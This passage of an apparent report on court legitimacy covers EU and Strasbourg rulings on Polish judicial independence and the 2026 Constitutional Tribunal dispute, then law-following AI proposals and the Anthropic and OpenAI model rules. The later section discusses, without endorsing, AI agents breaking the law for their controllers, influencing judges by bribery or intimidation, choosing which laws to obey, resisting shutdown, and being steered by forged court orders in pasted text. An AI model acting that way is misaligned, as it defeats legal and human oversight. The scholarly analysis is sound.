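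*LM* makes the presumption harder to rebut than *Solange II* or *Bosphorus* did. A litigant had to show a general decline in protection under *Solange II*, and an obvious failure in one case under *Bosphorus*. In *LM*, Celmer had to show a general failure and then a specific risk to himself.

After writing to the Polish courts, the High Court ordered his surrender in November 2018. It accepted that the deficiencies were systemic and affected the courts that would try him, but found that he had not shown that his own trial would be fundamentally unfair. The Irish Supreme Court upheld the order a year later.

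### Worse evidence, same test

As pressure on Polish judges increased, the EU Court ordered Poland in April 2020 to stop a new disciplinary chamber of its Supreme Court from hearing cases against judges, because the chamber's independence was in doubt. The District Court in Amsterdam, which handles all Dutch arrest-warrant cases, then asked the EU Court whether the situation was now bad enough to refuse every Polish warrant. It suggested that courts without independence no longer counted as the "judicial authorities" that may issue warrants.

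In *L and P* (December 2020) the EU Court ruled that Dutch judges could not refuse all Polish warrants. Doing so would amount to suspending the warrant system for Poland, a process only the European Council could start. It would also imply that no Polish court counted as a court under other EU rules, so Polish judges could no longer refer questions to Luxembourg. The Dutch judges had to consider the latest evidence, including anything officials had said about the suspect's case, but they still had to decide whether that particular suspect faced a real risk of an unfair trial.

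The EU Court had already condemned Poland's disciplinary rules for judges when it decided *X and Y* in February 2022. The Strasbourg court had also held that certain Supreme Court panels were not tribunals "established by law", because the politically dominated National Council of the Judiciary had proposed their members. The Amsterdam judges asked whether the council's role in appointing a judge was enough to refuse surrender. The EU Court held that it was not. To resist surrender, someone already convicted by a Polish court had to give specific information about the judges who had heard the case. Someone awaiting trial could not do that, since Polish courts allocate cases at random, but still had to point to something in their own situation or the case against them. The EU Court also counted it against refusal that a person could ask for a judge to be removed from the case after surrender.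 The Irish Supreme Court, which had asked much the same question about two other men, received the same answer.

Critics object that it is almost impossible for a suspect to succeed on the individual question. Codrut Moldovan could compare Romania's figures for his cell with a fixed minimum, but there is no comparable standard for political pressure. A suspect cannot know who will judge the case. The procedure also relies on information from the court whose independence is in doubt, and a judge who fears a disciplinary hearing is unlikely to admit that to the court in Dublin. Most suspects are of no interest to the government, so they have no specific evidence of a risk in their own case, but critics argue that a minister who can punish judges makes them cautious in every case, not only political ones.

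Defenders of the test argue that without it, foreign courts would treat every Polish judge as controlled by the government. Many Polish judges resisted the changes, and some faced disciplinary proceedings for it. Refusing all surrenders to Poland would have cut these judges off from the foreign courts that supported them. It would also have let people accused of ordinary violent crimes avoid trial by leaving the country.

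These are good reasons for not refusing every warrant, but weaker ones for leaving so much of the burden of proof on the suspect. Once a court has found that the deficiencies are systemic and affect the courts in question, it could presume a risk to the individual and require the issuing state to show that this person's judges will be independent. The EU Court has not adopted this presumption, which would protect suspects better and still let a Polish court that had kept its independence prove it.

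### *Solange* in reverse

Six years before *LM*, the German legal scholar Armin von Bogdandy and five co-authors suggested another use for a presumption about member states. They wrote *Reverse Solange* (*Common Market Law Review*, 2012) when many Europeans were worried about press freedom in Hungary. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so citizens generally could not invoke it if their government silenced newspapers under purely national law.

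Under the proposal, states would remain free to protect rights in their own way outside the scope of the Charter, so long as one could presume that they respected the essence of those rights. Isolated violations would not rebut the presumption. If violations became systemic and the state's own institutions did not correct them, any citizen could rely on EU citizenship to claim the essence of the right before a national court, which could then refer the matter to the EU Court. This would reverse the roles of 1974, because European law would set the condition that states had to meet.

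The proposal protects national autonomy by keeping the high threshold of *Solange II*, and respecting the "essence" of rights requires much less than full compliance with the Charter. Its main weakness is that it depends on national judges to refer cases, and a government that has captured its courts can stop those cases before they reach the EU Court. In 2018, Polish disciplinary officers began questioning judges who had referred questions about judicial independence to that court. However, a single determined judge can still refer a question, and the proposal was meant to give such judges the backing of EU law.

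The Court of Justice of the EU has not adopted *Reverse Solange*. In a case about the pay of Portuguese judges, decided in February 2018, it instead relied on a treaty article that requires every state to provide effective judicial protection in the fields that EU law covers. It inferred that every court that might rule on EU law must be independent, and it cited the Portuguese case repeatedly in *LM*. This approach protects only judicial independence, whereas von Bogdandy and his co-authors wanted to protect the essence of all fundamental rights. But the approach does not require proof of systemic violations, so the Commission can challenge a single law on appointing or disciplining judges.

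### Five vacancies in 2015

The Constitutional Tribunal decides whether Polish laws comply with the constitution. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the tribunal's 15 judges for nine-year terms. Three seats were due to fall vacant on 6 November 2015 and two more in December. On 8 October, before the parliamentary election of 25 October, the outgoing Sejm elected judges to all five. President Andrzej Duda, whom PiS had backed, did not swear any of them in, so they could not start work.

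PiS won the election. On 25 November the new Sejm declared that the October appointments had no legal effect, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night.

The next day the Tribunal ruled that the Sejm in office when a seat falls vacant must fill it. The old Sejm had still been in office on 6 November, so it had validly filled three seats, but it could not fill the two that fell vacant in December. Both parliaments had therefore broken the rule, the old one by electing two judges too many and the new one by electing three people to seats that were already filled. The Tribunal also held that the President had to swear in validly elected judges without delay and had no say in who sat on the court.

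The three judges validly chosen in October never took their seats. The judges the new Sejm chose for those seats, and two later replacements, became known in Poland as "doubles".

### The turf company

In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Xero Flor v. Poland*, a case involving one of the doubles, Mariusz Muszyński. Xero Flor grew turf, and Polish courts had awarded it reduced compensation for damage by wild game. The courts applied a government ordinance that the company considered unconstitutional, so it complained to the Constitutional Tribunal. A panel of five that included Muszyński discontinued the case in 2017.

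The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by a "tribunal established by law". To decide whether a faulty appointment violates this right, the Strasbourg judges used a test from an Icelandic case of 2020. They asked whether the appointment manifestly broke national law, whether the broken rule was fundamental or merely technical, and whether national courts had dealt effectively with the breach. They relied on these facts:

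- The new Sejm had elected Muszyński and two others to seats that the previous Sejm had already filled.
- The President had refused the oaths of the validly elected judges but took those of their rivals within hours, when both he and the Sejm knew that the Tribunal was about to rule.
- The Sejm and the President ignored that ruling and later ones. The Sejm twice passed provisions to force the three onto the bench, and the Tribunal struck down both before a further law succeeded.
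- The Prime Minister refused to publish those two judgments, although the constitution requires immediate publication.
- Polish law gave the company no way to challenge the election.

The judges unanimously found a violation but did not award the company its lost compensation, because they could not know what a properly composed panel would have decided. An unlawful appointment was enough to invalidate the hearing, whether or not it had changed the result.

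The European Court of Human Rights followed the Tribunal's own judgments of 2015 and 2016, which it saw no reason to question, rather than interpreting the Polish constitution afresh. The Polish government cited a 2017 ruling in which the Tribunal had upheld the law that admitted the three judges. The Strasbourg court gave that ruling "little, if any, weight" because the Tribunal had ignored its earlier judgments without substantive reasons, and because two of the five judges who gave the ruling were deciding on their own status. The court thus deferred to the Tribunal's rulings from before the three judges joined it, but not to the 2017 ruling.

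This made the breach "manifest" in a stricter sense than the German judges used in *PSPP*. Here the word meant "objectively and genuinely identifiable". Anyone could compare when a seat fell vacant with when each parliament sat, and could see that the Tribunal had confirmed the result several times. But the finding was limited to a panel on which Muszyński sat, and left open whether a panel without any doubles would have been a lawful tribunal.

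Some writers reject this account of 2015. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, from the conservative Hungarian think tank Alapjogokért Központ, describes a conflict between "democratically legitimized national authority" and "globalist" elites. It gives weight to the principle of discontinuation, under which a parliament's unfinished business lapses at the end of its term. However, the Tribunal had found in December 2015 that the three judges had been validly elected and lacked only their oaths. If the President could undo an election by withholding the oath, he would share the power to choose judges, which the constitution gives to the Sejm alone.

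### K 3/21 and the answer from Luxembourg

In March 2021 the EU Court held that Polish courts must be able to review how the National Council of the Judiciary had chosen candidates for the Supreme Court. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki then asked the Constitutional Tribunal whether the EU treaties, read in this way, were compatible with the Polish constitution. On 7 October 2021, in case K 3/21, the Tribunal ruled by twelve votes to two that they were not. It denied that national courts could use EU law to review the appointment of judges. In July it had already rejected the EU Court's power to order temporary measures concerning Polish courts. The Tribunal described the EU Court's case law on judicial protection as *ultra vires*.

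Unlike the German judges in *PSPP*, the Tribunal did not first put its objections to the EU Court. The appointments of some of its judges were also disputed, and the ruling made it harder for other courts to examine such appointments.

The Commission sued Poland in 2023, and the EU Court upheld every part of its case in December 2025, in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23). According to the Court's press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), both 2021 rulings violated effective judicial protection and denied the primacy of EU law. A member state cannot use its constitutional identity to avoid values it accepted when it joined, such as judicial independence. National courts also cannot decide for themselves where the EU's powers end. If they doubt that an EU act or an EU Court judgment is within those powers, they can only refer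 the question to the EU Court. On its face, this also excludes the German court's power to declare EU acts *ultra vires*.

The EU Court then went further than Strasbourg had and held that the Constitutional Tribunal itself was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It based this on the appointment of the three judges to occupied seats in December 2015 and on the choice of Julia Przyłębska as the Tribunal's president a year later. The Tribunal's general assembly nominates candidates for president, and its members got same-day notice of the meeting. One judge was absent, and eight of the 14 present refused to vote because they wanted a postponement so that the absent judge could attend. The assembly still nominated candidates without majority support, which was contrary to the Polish constitution.

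A former PiS prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" aimed at "depriving Poland of its sovereignty" (Notes From Poland, 2025). The objection has a serious basis, because the EU Court was ruling on a body that had denied the EU Court's authority, so it was in effect judging its own case. Poland's new government had also stopped defending the case, although Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* notes that the EU Court still examined the complaints for itself. But the finding about the appointments is well supported, because it rests on Polish constitutional rules and on what the Tribunal had said about them. The Strasbourg court, which had no stake in the dispute over EU powers, had reached the same view of the 2015 appointments four years earlier.

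The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski told Courthouse News that the judgment weakens the authority of the Tribunal's other rulings. Under *Xero Flor*, a lawyer could check who had sat in a case and rely on the ruling if the panel was properly composed. If the whole body does not count as a tribunal, even an uncontroversial ruling by lawfully appointed judges is in doubt, and people who have relied on it can no longer be certain of their legal position.

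### Attempts at repair

Donald Tusk's pro-European coalition took office in December 2023 and promised to restore the courts. It had enough votes to pass laws but not to override a presidential veto. In 2024 parliament adopted bills to reform the National Council of the Judiciary and the Constitutional Tribunal. President Duda sent them to the Tribunal instead of signing them, so the Tribunal could rule on its own reform. The government stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments.

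The EU's political institutions quickly restored their trust in Poland. In May 2024 the Commission withdrew its 2017 proposal on Poland, citing the new government's action plan and its recognition of the primacy of EU law, although most of the laws it had complained about were still in force. The withdrawal also deprived suspects like Celmer of the evidence that the EU Court had called particularly relevant.

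Well over two thousand judges had meanwhile got their posts through the politically dominated council. Removing them all at once would have been simple, but it would have set a precedent for the next government. In October 2024 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's members on constitutional law, warned against annulling all the appointments by statute and called for some form of individual assessment. Its reasoning resembles the argument for the individual question in *LM*, since the alternative in both cases is to condemn judges as a group.

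The dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal escalated in 2026, when the governing majority, which had been leaving seats there vacant, elected eight judges, enough for a majority of the Tribunal. President Karol Nawrocki, Duda's successor and also close to PiS, swore in some of them, including Sławomir Patyra in July, according to Do Rzeczy's *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (2026). He did not invite five others to take the oath. They took an oath in parliament instead, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them hear cases. Notes From Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026) reports that in September prosecutors charged officials of the Tribunal with keeping new judges out.

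The Venice Commission published an opinion on the oath in October. The next day one of the five, Maciej Berek, took his oath in the way the opinion had described. Siedlecka (2026), in *Bitwa o TK. Zmęczenie wojną Święczkowskiego rośnie*, writes that such an opinion is not law but is a strong argument that the oath was valid.

On 30 October the eight judges took over the building. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) explains that one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, relied on a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience the acting head when the leadership cannot function. She suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days for obstructing the Tribunal's work. Riot police kept the two men out. Święczkowski called it a "coup d'état", and the six remaining judges, all appointed under PiS, supported him.

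On 26 November a disciplinary panel extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months. Federalna's *Predsjednik Ustavnog suda Poljske suspendovan na 12 mjeseci zbog spora u pravosuđu* (2026) reports that the panel did so because he had excluded the five judges from cases and disregarded an interim order from the European Court of Human Rights telling the Polish authorities not to obstruct them. Święczkowski says the decision has no legal effect.

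The new leadership has started on the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska said in November that the Tribunal had decided no citizens' constitutional complaints in 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports that the eight judges voted on 4 December to allocate waiting cases alphabetically. A fixed order makes it harder for whoever runs the court to choose the judges for a sensitive case.

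### Telling repair from capture

Supporters of the rule of law disagree about these methods. The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, said the takeover "contravenes international standards on the independence of the judiciary" and criticised Nawrocki for refusing the oaths (Notes From Poland, *International Commission of Jurists criticises takeover of Polish constitutional court*, 2026). Maciej Nowicki of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights told the Associated Press that the legal basis for the suspensions was doubtful. He thinks Poland may need to appoint an entirely new bench under revised rules (ABC News, *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026). Schultz and Krzyżanowska (2026), in *Halloween at the Constitutional Tribunal*, reject the word "coup" and treat the takeover as an attempt to restore the Tribunal.

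Many of the signs that had exposed the capture of the Tribunal reappeared during the attempt to undo it:

| Observable sign | Under PiS | Under the Tusk government |
|---|---|---|
| The President withholds the oath from elected judges | Three judges in 2015 | Five judges in 2026 |
| The government does not publish judgments | Two judgments in 2016 | Publication stopped in 2024 |
| Part of the bench acts for the whole | Six judges voted on candidates for president in 2016 | Eight judges held that they formed a quorum in 2026 |
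| Judges help decide disputes about their own status | Two judges in the ruling of 2017 | Korwin-Piotrowska, whose own oath was in dispute, suspended the man who would not recognise it |

Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) makes the comparison about the quorum. Political closeness is another similarity. Święczkowski had been national prosecutor under the PiS government, and Berek is the "right-hand man" in the title of Notes From Poland's September article, *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026).

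An outsider who only counted such signs could not tell which side was capturing the court. The two periods differ in who had a lawful claim to the seats. The doubles of 2015 took seats that other people had already filled. Most of the evidence suggests that the parliament in office elected the judges of 2026 to real vacancies. The Tribunal held in 2015 that the President could not refuse judges the oath, and Strasbourg accepted this. The five judges therefore have a good claim to sit.

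A good claim to sit on the court does not give a judge the power to suspend its president, and the legal basis for the suspension is much less clear than the claim to sit. The new leadership has also removed Jarosław Wyrembak, who succeeded one of the original doubles, from the official list of judges. Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether his mandate has ended, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Z listy sędziów TK zniknęło jedno nazwisko* (2026). Someone could reasonably accept the new judges as judges and still doubt the suspension and the removal.

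No European court has yet found that the Tribunal is independent again. The EU Court's judgment of December 2025 does not settle the matter, because in infringement cases the court assesses the situation at the Commission's deadline for compliance, which here passed years before the new judges arrived. In *Solange II*, the German judges had more than a decade of case law to examine before they deferred. The reconstituted Tribunal has almost none, and its opponents have promised to treat its rulings as void. A change of government in the elections due in 2027 could also undo the change in its composition before it has built up a record.

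## What AI proposals and developers' rules say about courts

Lawyers in Poland now have to decide whose rulings to treat as law. AI agents that work for public bodies could face the same problem. Legal scholars and AI companies have begun to write about how such agents should treat the law, but much of this work mentions courts only briefly, even though its reasoning often depends on them.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars, is the most detailed proposal for law-following AI. It argues that in high-stakes settings, especially government, AI agents should refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law for whoever controls them. Officials often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain them. A government that replaced its staff with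 henchmen would also lose the employees who might have refused an unlawful order.

### Why law and not moral values

A developer could give an agent moral limits instead of legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues are uneasy about this because the developer would choose the limits. They call AI developers a "very narrow slice of the global population", a phrase they take from the investor Marc Andreessen. They also recall the controversy over Google's Gemini in early 2024, when its image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races. Critics concluded that the employees' politics had shaped the product.

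The scholars think law has a better claim than ethics to constrain an AI, because citizens in a republic have some control over the people who make the law. People also agree far more about the sources of law, such as constitutions, statutes and case law, than about the sources of ethics, and legal rules tend to be clearer than moral ones. Law also has established ways to settle disputes about what it requires, and ethics has nothing similar. The scholars do not claim that law alone is enough, or that an AI should never reason about morality.

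Courts provide much of what makes law preferable to a company's values. They settle disputes, and O'Keefe and colleagues list judicial review and interpretation by independent judges among the protections that make law legitimate. An AI that followed its own reading of the statutes against the courts would still be using a legal text, but it would lose much of this advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues also quote a stronger claim from a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique".

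### Whose reading should the AI use?

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should work out whether an action is illegal. It could rely on its own judgment, but they fear that it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and that being ready to act on them would threaten the stability of the legal order. This fear does not quite fit the police AI, whose reading is hardly unorthodox, since the dissenting judges share it. The case against acting on that reading has to rest on the need for courts to settle legal questions, because copies of the same system in hundreds of police departments would be applying a reading that the majority rejected.

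The scholars find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a legal duty as nothing more than a prediction of what courts will do. Someone who doubts this theory of law can still use such predictions to decide how to act under uncertainty. Predicting court decisions also ties the agent to a human authority. The scholars note a widely but not universally held view that conscientious people owe judicial interpretations "special solicitude", even when no judgment binds them. Such solicitude is weaker than deference as this report uses the term, because an agent could give a ruling great weight and still conclude that other reasons outweigh it.

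An AI agent cannot always rely on predicting how courts would rule, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. In the United States, the president can also interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates this to Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring AI agents to reject an interpretation the president had adopted would intrude on that power. They do not answer, which leaves a government agent without guidance when the executive's interpretation differs from the one it expects courts to adopt.

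If an action is lawful whenever a court would approve it, an agent also has an incentive to make its actions lawful by influencing the court. The scholars therefore bar the agent, when it predicts a ruling, from counting on its ability to bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, hide evidence illegally, commit perjury or persuade the president to grant it a pardon. These acts might change the outcome, but they don't affect whether the conduct is legal.

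One proposal would have an AI agent predict what an "appropriate court" would decide, which may differ from what the real court will do. It compares the agent with an American federal judge who has to apply a state's law and, when the state's decisions are unclear, must guess how its highest court would rule. The judge could not properly base that guess on the fact that the swing justice is easy to bribe. In this example the justice was corrupt before the judge started guessing, so the agent may not base its prediction on corruption, whether its own or other people's.

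This matters a great deal if a government has captured the courts, because an agent that simply forecast their behaviour would conclude that whatever the government wants is lawful. Leaving out corrupt influences avoids that result, but the agent then has to decide which influences are corrupt. A bribe is an easy case, but a judge whom the government lawfully appointed for his loyalty is a much harder one, and O'Keefe and colleagues' bar on bribery does not settle it. The bar also applies only to predictions, so it does not cover what an agent should do once a captured court has ruled.

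Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, is optimistic that AI can learn to predict courts. The paper cites research in which software forecast Supreme Court decisions with some success. It also cites the fact that appeal courts uphold over 90 per cent of American federal trial court decisions as evidence of a high level of agreement among lawyers. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeal courts often defer to the trial judge instead of deciding the question afresh. Boeglin also suggests that in a hierarchical court system, agreement with the Supreme Court must be an important measure of whether a legal answer is correct. On that view, the police AI would have some reason to think its reading was wrong.

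For uncertain cases, Boeglin quotes a procedure that O'Keefe proposed in 2022:

- If an action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it.
- If the action may be illegal, the agent gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant information without bias and obtains an opinion on the likely legal consequences. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to its user.
- Otherwise, the agent goes ahead.

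Asking for advice is sensible, but weighing the likely legal consequences suits a company better than a police force, because the consequences of an unlawful search may be very small for the police. O'Keefe and colleagues give this weakness of after-the-fact penalties as one of their reasons for wanting law-following agents in government.

### Textualists, traffic laws and other criticism

In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their discussions, which were often critical, without claiming that the participants agreed.

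Some of the criticism concerned interpretation. A law-following agent could be a textualist, who keeps to the wording of a law, or a purposivist, who looks to its aim. The agent's designer has to make that choice, and a very large number of agents would then apply it automatically. Deferring to courts would remove the choice wherever judges have already ruled, which is a good argument for deference. It would not help with new questions, where judges with different methods might reach different answers and the agent would have to decide which to imitate.

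Participants also noted that predicting judgments is only part of legal reasoning, because explanations are important in the legal system. A citizen who reads a forecast that the police would win learns very little about why the police may track a phone. Judges' published opinions are imperfect training material for explaining decisions, since they often omit part of the reasoning that led to the decision.

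Another worry was that perfect compliance might be undesirable. People dislike strict automatic enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The proceedings also describe research on European data protection rules, which suggests that automated monitoring could lead to the enforcement of rules that authorities rarely enforce, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement. Court rulings raise a similar problem. Human officials usually take time to learn of a new ruling and apply it unevenly, so a higher court may have time to correct a mistake before it spreads. If every AI agent changed its behaviour on the day of the judgment, that delay would disappear.

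### The single-judge problem

O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this danger. They imagine that one federal trial judge could change how every law-following agent in the country interprets the law. The more agents do, the more others would gain by influencing that judge. Even if all judges stayed honest and well protected from pressure, the arrangement would magnify the effects of their personal legal philosophies and mistakes.

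As a remedy, they suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress set a precedent in American election law by sending certain cases to three-judge panels because those cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

Random selection would make it harder for a litigant to pick a sympathetic judge, or for anyone to know in advance whom to bribe. It would do much less against a government that controlled appointments or discipline across the judiciary. Poland already assigned cases to judges at random when the EU Court of Justice found fault with its disciplinary rules for judges, and the judges selected were still subject to those rules.

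The panel would also rule only in the first instance, and appeals would still lead to the highest court, where a single vote can decide a case. In the phone-records example, if one judge in the narrow majority had voted the other way, every police AI that deferred to the court would have had to refuse the requests it now sends. Letting agents follow their own reading of the constitution has a similar weakness, because a developer could change the behaviour of all of them with one update. The developer would not have to hear both sides or give reasons in public, as a judge does, and nobody could appeal against the update to a higher court.

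### Unjust laws and illegitimate regimes

An agent that follows the law will sometimes encounter a law it should not follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in a survey of legal alignment, the wider field that uses legal rules, methods of interpretation and institutions to guide AI design. The paper treats compliance with law as a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient.

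They think the extreme cases are easy, because a robustly aligned AI will not comply with a law that supports genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find it harder to say what an AI should do about laws and court decisions that are not openly immoral but reinforce existing inequality, such as a tax that hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. This division roughly matches Raz's distinction between clear and great mistakes. A law that authorises genocide is clearly wrong, but showing that the tax is unjust would require studying its economic effects and the alternatives.

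Kolt and colleagues do not want the AI to choose which laws to follow. They warn that this could make the law less certain and less equally applied, and in time erode the rule of law. But they think AI systems that never resisted the law or contested an entrenched interpretation would create new and perhaps worse problems, because people have sometimes improved the law by breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise concede that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

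One response the survey mentions is to align AI with universal human rights in international law, even where a country's own law violates them. This would give the AI an outside standard, as the European Convention on Human Rights did for the Strasbourg court in *Bosphorus*. But that court would intervene only if the protection of rights was manifestly deficient, and judges decided whether it was. An AI told only to follow human rights could override a national court whenever it disagreed with the court about how to balance privacy against public safety.

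Boeglin limits the argument from legitimacy differently, claiming that law has a better claim to legitimacy than any rival set of rules "in democratic countries, at least", and that statutes have a stronger claim than judge-made law. Boeglin admits that American democracy has defects, including gerrymandered electoral districts and an unelected Supreme Court, but thinks rival moral theories have far less democratic support. Boeglin also worries that AI might absorb the values of countries that embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex. In general, Boeglin responds to complaints about flawed law by arguing that people should reform it for everyone instead of giving AI separate rules. That argument is persuasive where reform is possible, but it offers little to people whose government has closed the courts and elections to them.

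Boeglin suggests that agents could avoid being paralysed by the number of laws by concentrating on serious risks of breaking those that carry meaningful penalties and that authorities regularly enforce. This is practical advice for a shopping assistant in Ohio, but in an authoritarian state it could produce the wrong priorities, because the government may strictly enforce its censorship laws and ignore the constitution's guarantee of free speech.

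Boeglin, Kolt and colleagues, and O'Keefe and colleagues all base law's authority partly on democratic institutions, so their support for following the law carries a condition much like the "so long as" in *Solange*. They do not develop this condition into a test that an AI could apply to a particular court. No author is known to have applied *Solange* or *Bosphorus* to AI by name. The general agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it may look, because O'Keefe and Boeglin both co-wrote the survey by Kolt and colleagues and contributed to the workshop proceedings.

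O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, about what an AI should do when legal authority itself is in dispute. The scenario proposes that developers could train military AI systems to follow their best interpretation of the law during a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis, or to sit the crisis out and leave it to human soldiers. Following its own interpretation could put an AI on one side of an armed struggle. But even sitting out could decide the outcome if the army had come to depend on AI for its supplies and communications.

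Kolt and colleagues raise a further problem for any rule of deference. AI systems are starting to help draft legislation and interpret the law, and may come to write judicial opinions. They would then in effect be writing the law that they are subject to. If a judge adopted a draft from the same model that the police use, the police AI would be deferring to something close to its own opinion. The expertise and independence that justify deference would be missing, even though a human judge had signed the ruling. One response the survey discusses is to limit the role of AI in lawmaking and leave consequential legal decisions to humans.

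### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies already give their models written rules about law and power. Anthropic calls its document for Claude, its family of models, a constitution. Kolt and colleagues note that the 2023 version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that explains the values it wants Claude to have and how to weigh them.

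In the 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, to concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways. It reasons that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and other citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Claude's refusal is meant to replace it. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider:

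- *Process.* Did people gain or use the power through methods widely recognised as fair, or through fraud, coercion, deception or "circumvention of legal and constitutional constraints"?
- *Accountability.* Is the power still subject to meaningful checks, and can others contest or undo it later?
- *Transparency.* Do the people involved act openly, or do they rely on concealment?

A government that ignored a court ruling against it would do badly on the tests of process and accountability. So would one that filled occupied seats on a constitutional court and refused to publish the court's judgments, as the Polish government did. The tests therefore help somewhat in recognising a captured court. They do not address ordinary disagreement about the law, so Claude could not use them to decide whether to act on the majority's reading or the dissenters' in the phone-records example.

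Anthropic includes the rule of law among the many values Claude should weigh, but does not think legality alone settles what Claude should do. It describes human conscience as a "backstop" for cases where the law permits something morally catastrophic or changes for the worse, and wants Claude to act as a backstop too. This resembles Kolt and colleagues' view of law as a lower bound.

Anthropic is stricter about how Claude may object. Claude can refuse to take part and say it disagrees, but it should not deceive the people it works for, sabotage a task, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic points out that refusal can be a way to gain influence, and wants Claude's objections "aimed centrally at non-participation" rather than at controlling what happens. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or otherwise taken over the normal chain of authority, it should stop helping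 and become passive.

The document also says that if Claude finds itself persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it. Claude should be similarly suspicious of moral arguments whose conclusions seriously conflict with values most people share, however convincing each step seems. A claim that a court has lost its legitimacy is sometimes true, as it was of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, but it deserves the same suspicion, because a user who wanted Claude to disregard a judgment would have every reason to make it.

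OpenAI relies more on a fixed order of authority. The first draft of its specification, which it announced in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the rule "Comply with applicable laws". The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* gives instructions five levels of authority. Root rules come first. They are mostly prohibitions, including one on violating laws, and no one can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context can override. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* calls an earlier version of this structure "deontological", meaning that it works by rules rather than by weighing consequences.

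Courts have no level of their own in this order. By default, quoted text and search results have no authority either, so if the police officer pasted the phone-records judgment into the conversation, the model would treat it as information and not as an instruction. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise anyone could control the model with a forged court order. But it means the judgment can affect the model's behaviour mainly by showing what the law is, and so what the rule against violating laws prohibits.

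That rule cannot settle the police example by itself, because the result depends on whose reading of the constitution the model uses. If it uses its own, the request is illegal and the root rule forbids it, whatever the police department wants. If it uses the court's, the request is lawful and the department's instruction normally prevails.

OpenAI also has limits that do not depend on court approval, such as its commitment never to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. A ruling that allowed the police to collect everyone's location would not remove that limit, although a request about one suspect probably falls outside it. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction", so at least in that situation OpenAI shares Anthropic's preference for declining over resisting. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the chain of command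 should help agents fill in missing details while they carefully control their effects on the real world.

### Who should write the rules?

Critics object to private companies making these decisions at all. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies often choose the principles with little public input or scrutiny, and could exercise arbitrary power over users and everyone else the systems affect. Objections come from both the political right and left. Andreessen has described how opponents see alignment work as the creation of a "thought police", and other critics have long argued that AI systems reproduce bias against disadvantaged groups.

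The companies can reply that they publish their rules. OpenAI has released the Model Spec into the public domain and invites public discussion of it. The company says it imposes root rules only where it thinks they are necessary for the wide range of people who will use its models, and users and developers can change many of the defaults. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that a company must do some alignment work to make a useful product, since customers want systems they can control. Some researchers have also drawn principles from public deliberation, though Kolt and colleagues regard these projects as exceptions.

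Publishing the rules is better than keeping them secret, but OpenAI acknowledges that the public version may omit details and that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. A citizen therefore cannot learn from the document alone how a police department's model would treat a court ruling. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to see the specifications and system prompts that companies actually use, with redactions where necessary, and want independent experts to test whether models comply with the law.

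Following the law would reduce the companies' discretion without eliminating it, because someone would still have to decide which laws an agent follows and which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several options: the places where the agent operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, user or the people it affects are located. Choosing a country also means choosing its courts. If an agent on an Irish server helped a German prosecutor with a Polish arrest warrant, the courts of all three countries could have a claim to its deference, along with those in Luxembourg and Strasbourg.

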